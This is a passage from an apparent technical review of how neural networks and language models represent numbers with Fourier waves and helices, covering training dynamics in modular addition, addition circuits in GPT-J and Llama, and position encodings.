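dŵ(r)/dt = C·û(r)·v̂(r) − λ·ŵ(r),

where û(r) has the same meaning as in the margin proof and the star reverses the phase. No other frequency appears in these equations, so each one grows or shrinks independently. The derivation never assumes that waves are useful for adding. They come from the shifts in the data.

### Runaway growth and a survival threshold

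If the three strengths are equal and their phases line up, the equations reduce to ds/dt = C·s² − λ·s. The stronger a frequency is, the faster its growth rate rises, so a small initial lead becomes a large one. With C = 1 and no weight decay, three frequencies in one neuron would develop as follows.

| Strength at time 0 | At time 5 | At time 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
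| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The first frequency starts 25% stronger than the second and ends up 3.5 times as strong. With weight decay, a frequency grows only if its initial strength is above λ/C. At λ = 0.06, the weakest of the three frequencies decays toward zero, and above λ = 0.10 all three do, leaving the neuron inactive.

Wang and colleagues proved a more general version, in which strengths and phases start at random. If one frequency would be the first to grow without limit in the absence of decay, and would do so before time C/λ, it comes to dominate the neuron. Meanwhile, the phases of u and v come to add up to the phase of w, as the margin theorem requires. In a real network, the growth levels off once the weights are large enough to change the predictions.

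To test the approximation, the researchers ran it alongside ordinary training from the same starting weights, with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the approximation predicted the right one for 93% of those. Guessing would be right a third of the time, because there are only three possible frequencies. The derivation also implies that an activation function without a squared term should fail, and networks with tanh, which lacks one, did generalise very poorly. ReLU networks generalised well, although the derivation doesn't strictly cover them because ReLU has a kink at zero.

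The experiment mentioned earlier, in which they randomised a tenth of the training labels, used p = 113, 2,000 neurons, 80% of the pairs and four strengths of weight decay.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all fitted | all fitted | none right |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | almost all right |
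| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | generalises well |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

Decay shrank most neurons towards zero, and the few that grew were mostly concentrated on one frequency. The correctly labelled examples supplied nearly all the push on those neurons. This fits a threshold, but the equations don't explain the top row. They predict that the leading frequency will still dominate each neuron without decay, so the failure must come from something the approximation leaves out.

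Gradient descent does not always learn a rule first. At the start of these runs, the error fell faster on randomly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting pairs of examples that share an input number and a label, because such examples reinforce each other. Correctly labelled examples never share both, because changing one number always changes the answer, but randomly labelled examples sometimes do. The researchers then replaced the random labels with a second rule under which changing one number also always changes the answer. They predicted that the error would fall first for whichever rule covered fewer of the examples, and it did.

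### A prediction without circles

Researchers can apply the same method to other tasks before training a network on them. Wang and colleagues chose XOR, which compares two binary numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 101 XOR 011, which gives 110, or 6.

XOR's signatures rearrange the numbers without shifting them around a cycle. Their shared eigenvectors are the Walsh–Hadamard patterns. Each pattern assigns a number +1 if a chosen set of its bits contains an even number of ones, and −1 if it contains an odd number. For the numbers 0 to 3, the patterns are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Because each pattern takes at most two values, the patterns do not place the numbers around a circle. When the researchers trained a network on the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew did concentrate on single patterns, with the same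 pattern in u, v and w.

This is a success for the method, but it is not evidence for the learning account over the computation account. XOR is also a group operation, and its irreducible representations are these same patterns of +1 and −1. The group version of the margin theorem therefore also implies that each neuron uses a single pattern.

### A lottery inside each neuron

Since every frequency in a neuron grows independently, the starting weights decide which one wins. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* compares this to a lottery. Each frequency's ticket consists of its initial size and how far its phases are from lining up. In that paper's networks both inputs use the same weights, so the relevant misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ, where φ is the input phase and ψ the output phase. If α and β are the input and output strengths, then early in training

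dα/dt ≈ 2p·α·β·cos D and dβ/dt ≈ p·α²·cos D.

A frequency with D near zero grows quickly, while one with D near 180° shrinks at first. As a frequency grows, it aligns faster, which makes it grow faster still. In simulations, the winning frequency typically started out fairly large and fairly well aligned. The proof covers a simpler case, in which all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size and the best-aligned one wins with high probability. It also assumes squared activations, training on every pair and no weight decay, so a neuron can settle on one wave even without a penalty on large weights.

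This weakens one piece of evidence for the computation account, which is that trained one-hot networks use every frequency, as the margin theorem predicts. If each neuron independently ends up with a frequency at random, a wide network will cover all the frequencies roughly evenly by chance.

The squarish waveforms in ReLU networks may also be a by-product of the networks' gradients, whether or not the shape helps them add. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that a ReLU neuron's updates include multiples of its main frequency, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the multiple. A square wave is a cosine with such multiples added.

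### Inputs that favour some frequencies

One-hot inputs contain every frequency equally. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs that contain some frequencies more strongly than others. Its networks receive two numbers, a and b, each encoded as a fixed pattern x of p values shifted by that number of places. They have to output the same pattern shifted by a + b places. The usual one-hot task is the case where x has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

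Their method describes training from very small weights as two alternating steps. At first all neurons are dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. In the first step, each dormant neuron's weights rotate towards the direction with the highest utility, which is the average inner product between the neuron's output and the network's remaining error. In the second, some neurons become large enough to affect the output, then grow quickly and reduce the error. This changes the remaining error, so the neurons that are still dormant begin to rotate towards a new direction.

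For modular addition with squared activations, a neuron of unit weight size has its highest utility when all its weights are on the strongest frequency of x. That utility is

√(2/(27p³)) · |x̂(r)|³,

where |x̂(r)| is the strength of frequency r in the pattern. Once neurons have learned that frequency, it drops out of the utility and the next strongest takes its place. In an example with p = 20, the pattern had strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. The network learned them in that order. According to the formula for the loss, the three steps remove about 76%, 19% and 5% of the initial error. Because utility depends on the cube of the strength, each frequency starts with one eighth of the utility of the one before.

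Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the result to sequences of k elements from any finite group. A network learns the group's irreducible representations one at a time, and at each step it picks the one with the largest value of

‖x̂(ρ)‖^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2),

where ‖x̂(ρ)‖ is the strength of representation ρ in the encoding, n is the size of its matrices, and C is 1 or 2 depending on whether it is real or complex. With one-hot inputs all the strengths are 1, so smaller matrices come first. A real representation with 2 × 2 matrices scores 0.71 times as much as a real one-dimensional one when k = 2, but only 0.25 times as much when k = 5. This may explain why earlier researchers, who combined only two elements at a time, had trouble detecting a consistent order.

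For ordinary addition on a cycle, a one-hot encoding does not determine which frequencies are learned first, so that depends on the starting weights. To simplify the analysis, both papers use squared error, train on every possible input, and assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. They also keep the encoding fixed, whereas a transformer learns its embeddings. The theorems therefore explain why waves appear in the weights that take a number as input, but not why a trained embedding forms a few circles.

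The order of learning is also related to usefulness. In these tasks the pattern x is both the input and the required output, so learning the strongest frequency removes the most error. We would expect the network to learn it first if training favoured whatever brought the largest improvement for a given weight size.

### Symmetry first, shape afterwards

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, give a different order of events for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets unseen ones right. In their account, the network first memorises the training examples. Its answers then come to respect the symmetries of the task, and it begins to generalise. Its embeddings settle into a recognisable shape only after that.

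For modular addition, the symmetries are a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). Hwang and Park measured how far a network's predictions differ between inputs that should give the same answer. They did the same for two other kinds of task:

- In the graph tasks, a network learns the shortest distance between points on a path, cycle, cylinder, hypercube or lattice. If one point lies on a shortest path between two others, the two shorter distances must add up to the longer one.
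- In the comparison tasks, a network learns which of two people is older, taller or heavier. If A is older than B and B is older than C, then A must be older than C.

The embeddings formed shapes that matched the task, including grids when the task was not cyclic. Across 20 training runs per task, only networks whose symmetry violations fell below a threshold reliably reached perfect test accuracy, though the threshold was not perfectly sharp.

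That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that confidently gets every sum right must respect both symmetries of addition. Hwang and Park's interventions are more informative. When they penalised symmetry violations, networks generalised sooner, up to 100 times sooner in the runs without weight decay. But such a penalty can also give the network answers missing from its training data. If the network has seen 3 + 5 but not 5 + 3, requiring the two predictions to agree amounts to an extra training example.

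They also offer a proof that the symmetries of addition lead to a closed helix, meaning a loop that winds round several circles at once. The proof needs extra assumptions. It starts by placing the p numbers on an interval whose ends are joined, which is already a loop. It also shows only that the result is topologically equivalent to a circle, which allows any amount of stretching and bending. It does not produce sine waves or select any frequencies.

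The lookup table that Morwani and colleagues built is a counterexample to the broader claim. Its answers are perfectly commutative and associative, but its weights favour no frequency, so symmetric answers do not imply a circular representation. To explain the final stage, Hwang and Park also rely on a bias towards small weights and few dimensions, which is close to the computation account's explanation.

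The claim that shape comes last also depends on how researchers measure shape. Hwang and Park used principal components of the embeddings, which show a clear shape only once a few dimensions dominate. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* examined individual neurons in a grokking run with p = 23. Single frequencies had started to emerge in them by the end of memorisation, when the network still failed on every unseen pair except those it had seen in reverse order. Weight decay then removed the other frequencies.

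### With and without weight decay

Two of these results seem to contradict each other. Hwang and Park trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs without weight decay, and it got every unseen sum right. Wang and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on 80% of the pairs without weight decay, but it got none of the unseen sums right.

The most obvious difference is the labels. Hwang and Park's experiment was ordinary modular addition, so one rule fitted every training example. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, about 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples had random labels, which no rule fits. The network had to store these as exceptions, and nothing shrank the weights that stored them. The wrong labels also make the gradient noisier. Wang and colleagues' bound on the variance of the gradient's random part is proportional to (1 − ρ + α)/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of pairs used for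 training and α is the fraction of wrong labels. With ρ = 0.8, increasing α from 0 to 0.1 raises this ratio from 0.25 to 0.375.

But a network can still learn to add when some labels are wrong, since a weight decay of just 0.0001 was enough for Wang and colleagues' network to generalise. The most likely explanation is that networks can learn the rule from clean data without weight decay but need a small amount when the data are noisy. Differences in starting weights, optimiser or training time could also contribute. Training Wang and colleagues' network with clean labels and no weight decay would show whether the wrong labels made the decay necessary.

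Either way, weight decay is not necessary for generalisation. Hwang and Park suggest that it mainly simplifies the representation afterwards, and that gradient descent has a mild tendency towards small weights even without it.

### Changing the learning rule

If the course of training matters, changing the learning rule should change the solution a network learns. *Grokking Can Be Steered* tests this on addition modulo 31, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Every learning rule in the study that led to generalisation produced the same kind of Fourier solution. The solutions differed most clearly in how many neurons they used.

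The researchers measured this with an effective number of neurons,

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. The value is 256 if all the neurons in a layer have equal outgoing weights, and 1 if a single neuron has all of them. Standard training with the Adam optimiser gave about 154. The researchers then rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer so that every neuron received an equally large update signal, without changing its direction. The effective number rose to about 254, while test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

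A further experiment supports the idea of a survival threshold. Rescaling only each neuron's weight decay, with the gradients unchanged, had the same effect, while equalising the gradients with each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay held fixed had almost no effect. So a neuron stays in use if its gradient is large enough relative to its decay, much as a frequency does in Wang and colleagues' equations. The timing also fits, since the neurons were almost equally active when the network first fitted its training data, and activity became concentrated during the delay before it generalised.

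This experiment is a problem for the computation account because the two versions have nearly the same weight size, margin and training loss. They are about equally efficient by the account's most exact measure, so efficiency cannot explain why standard training produces the concentrated one. The experiment is also a problem for a version of the learning account in which early events fix the outcome. When the researchers equalised the gradients only after a network had generalised, its neurons still spread out, mostly within 300 epochs (passes through the training data).

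Some learning rules never found the Fourier solution. Feedback alignment, which replaces part of the gradient calculation with fixed random matrices, fitted the training data, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Sign-SGD, which keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, did the same. A solution with small weights existed in these cases too, but training did not find it. The paper's explanation is that these rules can sustain weights that do nothing for the training examples, which weight decay would otherwise remove.

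### Weight decay as a price

Defenders of the computation account can reply to much of this, with good reason, that weight decay penalizes large weights and that this penalty sets the survival threshold. A frequency survives only if it improves the scores fast enough to overcome the decay.

Even the first updates, before weight decay matters much, increase the quantity in the margin theorem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* shows that while the weights are small, reducing the loss is equivalent to raising the average margin. For one-hot inputs, the highest utility of a neuron in Kunin and colleagues' analysis is √(2/27)/p^1.5, and the largest margin in the theorem is √(2/27)/(√p·(p − 1)). These differ only by a factor of p/(p − 1), because utility compares the correct answer with the average of all answers and the margin compares it with the wrong ones. With squared activations,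 then, the weight pattern that grows fastest at first also gives the largest margin for a given weight norm. Finding that each neuron's weights form a single wave therefore doesn't show which account is right.

The explanations based on learning and on the weight penalty differ more on which frequencies a network uses. When p is prime, all frequencies incur the same penalty, since multiplying every number by a constant turns one frequency into another and leaves the sums correct. The penalty therefore cannot explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer ended up with its five frequencies. Starting weights can explain such choices, and researchers have used them to predict which frequencies small networks end up using. The penalty may better explain how many frequencies a network uses. The way it grows gives a plausible reason why networks with trained embeddings use only a few, and the theorems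 about learning order do not cover those networks.

A sharper test would start from a network that already adds correctly with a lookup table, and train it on every pair with weight decay. The network would have almost no error left to reduce, so if its weights turned into waves, the main reason would be weight decay's penalty on their size. Grokking comes close to this experiment, because the circles become clear after the network has fitted its training data, but the waves begin to form before that point.

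## Adding ordinary numbers: helices inside language models

Language models trained on general text place numbers on several circles at once, together with a straight line, and use this arrangement to add. Circles look like an odd choice for ordinary sums. The margin theorem covers only addition on a cycle, so it doesn't apply here.

### 27 + 38 on four circles

A circle of period 10 gives the last digit of a sum, and a rough estimate of the sum's size gives the other digits. For example, if the sum ends in 5 and is in the sixties, it must be 65.

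The periods that matter most in language models are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding the angles for 27 and 38 on each circle and dropping full turns gives the following:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 38 | Total | What this fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 136.8° | 234° | its last two digits are 65 |

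The other circles are useful because consecutive numbers such as 64, 65 and 66 are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, so a little noise would confuse them. Without noise, that circle would narrow the answer to 65 or 165, and a line that grows with the number would separate those two. The network could use all four periods T by scoring each candidate c with the sum of cos(2π(65 − c)/T) over them.

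| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 or 66 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 63 or 67 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 55 or 75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 165 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The short periods increase the gap between 65 and its neighbours from 0.002 to 2.88. Apart from 165, which the line has to rule out, the closest competitors are now 55 and 75, so a network that adds this way should tend to make mistakes of exactly 10.

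### Slow waves and fast waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found an early version of this division of labour. They further trained GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model trained on general text, on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then filtered waves out of the outputs of its attention layers, its MLPs or both, and remeasured its accuracy.

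| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (periods above about 10) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The slow waves came mostly from the MLPs and gave the approximate size of the answer. Without them, the model made errors of 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. The fast waves, which came more from attention, gave remainders. When the researchers removed the fast waves from attention, the model's errors were smaller than 6.

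### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the slow and fast parts in a single shape, a helix. They studied three models that had no extra training on sums and that each read a number below 100 as one token. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

The researchers modelled the residual stream at the token for a number a as

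h(a) = C · [a, and cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is one matrix fitted to all the numbers together. This is a helix with four circles and one line. It has nine terms, though the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight contribute.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the helix point for the right one. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer, and compared it with patching in the real vector, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a nine-term polynomial in *a*. The results below show each method's effect at its best layer as a share of the real vector's effect.

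| Task | Principal components | Circles only | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 74% | 82% | 86% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 83% | 88% | 95% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 96% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 85% | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 71% | 65% | 68% | 44% |

The first row is strong evidence because the first nine principal components preserve as much variation as any nine directions can, yet the helix preserved more of what the model uses to add. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, while one fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect. Deleting the helix directions did about as much damage as deleting the whole vector.

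The model also stores information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. The helix did worse than principal components at multiplication, division and solving for x, so those tasks probably use other structure as well. The fit covers only numbers up to 99, and GPT-J's largest principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### How GPT-J gets from two helices to one

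Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers by patching attention heads and MLPs at the last token, where the answer appears:

- Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
- MLPs in layers 14–18 produce a helix for a + b, with help from a few heads.
- MLPs in layers 19–27, again with a few heads, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

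A small part of the model performs most of the addition. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads recovered 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs recovered 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b described the model's state at the last token better than 27 principal components did.

These experiments show that the model uses the input helices, that an answer helix appears, and roughly where each happens, but not how the MLPs turn two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method a "clock", after the algorithm that multiplies coordinates using the angle-addition formulas, but they couldn't isolate that multiplication in the model. An answer helix is weak evidence for it, because a model that stores every number on a helix may represent 65 that way however it worked out 27 + 38, even if it recalled a memorized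 answer.

The evidence is weaker still for Llama 3.1-8B, where the answer helix accounted for less of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different MLP design lets it use another method. Each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, so it could in principle do the clock algorithm's multiplication directly.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the scoring example above. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. A failure to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. The researchers instead attribute the errors to the final step. The scores usually repeat every 10 numbers, so the answers 10 above and below the right one also score highly. Smaller numbers also generally score higher, which makes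 the lower answer more likely.

### Would a line do?

A model could also add by moving along a line, which would need only one dimension. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number representations and adding positions on it. The fit had an R² of 0.997, but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 means a typical error of about 1.6, and an error of 0.5 is enough to make the rounded answer wrong.

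"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" suggests that models use circles as a kind of error correction, which applies the computation account to ordinary sums. The argument from noise is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that models have circles for this reason. GPT-J already has circles for the exact digits, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its line more precise. The circles may therefore be the cause of the line's imprecision rather than a response to it. A better test would be to train a model that can't use circles and measure how precise its line becomes.

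### One helix or a circle for each digit?

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the same kind of representation differently, proposing that a model stores each digit on its own ten-point circle. Their probes recovered every digit of numbers up to 2,000 with an average accuracy of 91% in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases rarely exceeded 20% accuracy, and a probe that used one circle for the whole value was correct less than 1% of the time.

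They also intervened on the circles by rotating them half a turn. For example, in the prompt "375 + 0 =", rotating the tens-digit circle should change 375 to 325. Depending on which digit's circle they rotated, Llama gave exactly the intended number 10–15% of the time and came close about half the time. A similar intervention along a line gave the exact number less than 1% of the time. So the circles affect the output, but the model probably has other information about the number too.

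A digit circle and a helix are hard to tell apart. Turning a smooth circle of period 100 back by 16.2° puts the numbers 20 to 29 between 55.8° and 88.2°, closer to 72°, the position of the digit 2, than to any other digit's position. Without noise, a probe for the tens digit would therefore work perfectly on a helix that stores no separate tens digit. Half a turn would also change the tens digit by five, as in the intervention. Levy and Geva found that most of Llama's wrong answers to sums of seven numbers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, which rules out a simple noisy line but fits both kinds of circle.

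The two descriptions differ on whether 29 sits beside 30, as on a smooth circle, or at the same point as 20, as on a circle for the tens digit. This matters for addition because, with separate digit circles, the tens digits of 27 and 38 add up to 5 and the model needs another step to carry the 1. On the smooth circle, the angles for 27 and 38 add up to 234°, or 6.5 tens, which already includes the carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a circle of period 100 to GPT-J's representations of numbers, leaving out those that end in 3, and then checked where the missing numbers fell. For example, 93 landed between 89 and 95. This favours a smooth circle, at least in GPT-J.

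Models that write a long answer one digit at a time may combine the two. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In the final layer, its states formed a group for each output digit, with subgroups for the amount carried. Between the groups, the states varied smoothly with what the researchers call the carry potential:

Φ = (next column's total)/10 + (the total of the column after that)/100 + …

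The true carry is Φ rounded down. In the tens column of 27 + 38, the digits add up to 5 and Φ is 15/10 = 1.5. Their sum is 6.5, the quantity that the circle of period 100 represents. The model's errors clustered between the groups, as one would expect if noise pushed Φ past a whole number. The grouping by output digit is less surprising, because the final layer has to output a digit.

The helix may be less important in models that split numbers into single digits. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for the directions through which a model's internal state controls its answer. In Llama 3.1-8B, the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves recovered 84% of the full effect. In Gemma4-12B, which splits numbers this way, they recovered only 23%. The Gemma measurements come from layer 43 of 48, just before the model writes its first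 digit, and 9 of the 22 directions there distinguish the ten digits from one another. Earlier layers might look more like a helix. Even so, a helix that works well for single-token numbers in one family of models does not explain how language models add in general.

### A collection of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that each model relies on many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than a single method. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. Many rules together raise the score of the correct answer, which no single rule can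 identify.

About 200 neurons per layer were enough to explain most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91% of the most important ones to a rule. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

Many of these rules are what we would expect if individual neurons read parts of a helix. A neuron that reads the circle of period 2 responds to even or odd numbers, one that reads the circle of period 10 responds to particular last digits, and one that reads a slow wave or the line responds to a range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J by modelling the inputs to its most important neurons, about 1% of the total, as waves and lines in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75% of the performance.

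*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) connects the two descriptions more directly. In Llama 3.1-8B, the two inputs come together in the MLP at layer 18, where the researchers identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, that compute the sum. They form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for one Fourier period and writes it to the matching circle. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months. The researchers could change the model's answers by moving these circles to the angles for a different sum, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

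The helix and the rules mostly describe the same mechanism at different levels. The helix describes what the neurons read and write, while the rules describe when individual neurons respond. The remaining disagreement is about how regular the mechanism is. A neuron that reads only the circle of period 10 should respond in the same way to sums of 15, 45 and 95, whereas a memorised rule can have gaps. Nikankin and colleagues found such gaps, in which neurons didn't respond to some problems that fit their rule. Irregular rules could also help explain the quarter of performance that Kantamneni and Tegmark's model of the neurons lost.

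### Giving a network the circles

If circles make addition easier, a network that starts with them should need less training. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with hand-built number embeddings. The method, Fourier Number Embedding, represents a whole number as one token and uses one circle per digit, with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The network outputs each digit of its answer as one of ten points on a circle.

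When trained from scratch to add six-digit decimal numbers, a 38-million-parameter network with FoNE reached 99% accuracy after 6,400 examples, while networks with standard embeddings needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. A one-layer FoNE network with 8.3 million parameters reached 97% with 200,000 examples.

Circles don't account for all of FoNE's performance, because FoNE also puts each number in a single token and provides a separate output for each digit. On the researchers' multiplication test, FoNE scored 98.6%, compared with 81.2% for one token per digit and 8.1% for Llama's usual tokens. The gaps were much smaller on decimal addition, where the scores were 100%, 99.9% and 97.9%. Yet circles are less useful for multiplication than for addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) explains that wave codes turn addition into a simple local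 operation on the encoding. Multiplying by 3 triples every angle, but multiplying by 7 requires a different change, so no single rotation rule covers both. Much of FoNE's advantage in multiplication therefore probably comes from its single-token numbers and separate digit outputs.

A closer comparison replaced each digit's circle with a single number, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7]. That network reached 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better in six. But transformers rescale vectors to a standard size, which makes 888888 and 999999 almost identical in this encoding. Giving each digit ten entries, with a 1 in the entry for its value, would avoid the problem without a circle and would be a fairer test of whether the circle itself helps.

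FoNE also shows that addition does not require all the periods found in language models. Networks with base period 10 alone scored 100% on addition, the same as networks with 2, 5 and 10, while networks with base period 5 alone scored below 2% because that period cannot distinguish 2 from 7. The extra circles may protect a large, noisy model against small errors, as in the scoring example. Language models may have them more because of the training text than because of addition, since Fu and colleagues found the same periods in how often numbers appear in that text.

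More importantly, FoNE fixes the circles before training begins. Its results show that gradient descent can train a network to use circles well, but not that it would create circles because they are useful. Showing that would require a network that develops circles during training because they help it add.

In earlier work, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on sums from random starting weights, without any general text. It reached 94.4% accuracy but developed no fast waves in its embeddings or outputs. It often missed the answer by one, a kind of mistake that circles of short period prevent. The smaller GPT-2 reached only 54% under the same conditions. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a model trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

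Training on addition did not produce circles in the smaller network, even though it had the most accuracy to gain from them. Its accuracy improved when the researchers supplied embeddings that contained circles, but those embeddings also hold other information about numbers, so the improvement may not be due to the circles alone. Whether training produces circles may also depend on the format of the task, because Fu and colleagues found that addition can produce them when numbers span several tokens.

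## Positions and character counts: constant offsets and limited room

Attention compares vectors by their inner products, which take no account of word order, so a transformer needs some other source of information about where each token stands. The engineers who designed the first transformer, in 2017, supplied it with circles. To each token's embedding they added a fixed vector made of pairs of coordinates. For a frequency ω, the pair at position t is

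(cos ωt, sin ωt).

*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) compares these pairs to the hands of a clock. The fastest hand completes a turn about every 6.28 tokens and the slowest about every 62,800.

### Looking back a fixed distance

Moving k positions forward rotates the pair by the angle ωk, with the same kind of two-by-two matrix that computed "five months later". This matrix, R(k), depends on k but not on t. An attention head can therefore look back k tokens from anywhere in the text. Its matrices turn the current position's pair back by k steps and leave the earlier positions' pairs alone, which gives position s the score

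cos(ω(t − k − s)).

This is largest at s = t − k. For example, if the wave has a period of 12 tokens, position 20 is at 600°, or 240°. Turning it back three steps gives 150°, the angle of position 17. Position 5 is also at 150°, but slower waves distinguish it from position 17. Looking back a fixed distance is useful because many patterns in text, such as common word pairs, depend on how far apart tokens are rather than where they occur.

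The circles make this possible but don't guarantee it. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) explains that the inner product of two such codes depends only on the distance between their positions, but a head first multiplies the codes by two learned matrices. These destroy the property unless they rotate or rescale each sine-cosine pair, so training has to find ones that do.

Rotary encoding, which Llama and many other recent models use, removes the need to find them. It adds nothing to the embedding. Instead, each head rotates its vector q for the current position by R(t) and its vector v for an earlier position by R(s). Undoing one rotation partly cancels the other, so the score is

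(R(t)q)·(R(s)v) = q·R(s − t)v,

which depends on position only through the distance s − t.

Engineers chose both of these shapes, so they are evidence that circles make fixed offsets easy to compute, but not that training would produce circles for that reason. GPT-2 is a better case because its position vectors start out random and change during training.

### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, each with 768 entries in the smallest version. Three principal components capture about 90% of their variation, and in those three dimensions the positions trace a helix. The helix is clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models (four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained on different data). It is much rougher in the ninth, GPT-2-XL.

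*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) finds that learned position vectors occupy fewer dimensions than the engineers' original code and rely more on slow waves. The similarity between learned vectors also fades smoothly with distance, whereas in the original code each position is far more similar to itself than to its neighbours.

There are two common explanations for the helix. The first is that the same rotation and shift along the axis move every position by k steps, so attention heads can look back k tokens with a single matrix. The second is that position vectors must be far enough apart to distinguish, but very long vectors cause problems, so a long curve has to bend back on itself to fit in the limited room. Transformers also rescale vectors, which makes points on a line through the origin almost indistinguishable.

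A straight line fails on the first count as well. If positions lie on a line, then for a given current position the score can only rise or fall steadily with s, so it can't peak k tokens back. But a line is a weak rival. Suppose position s sits on a parabola, at (s, s²), and the head turns the current position into (2(t − k), −1). The score is then

2s(t − k) − s² = (t − k)² − (s − (t − k))²,

which peaks exactly k tokens back, from any t. So the need for fixed offsets doesn't by itself explain the sine waves. What rules out the parabola is its size, since s² passes one million before the end of GPT-2's context.

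If one fixed matrix maps each position's vector to the next, and all the vectors have the same length, then over a long enough sequence every coordinate must be a constant plus a sum of sine waves. The steady drift along the helix's axis can be part of a very slow wave.

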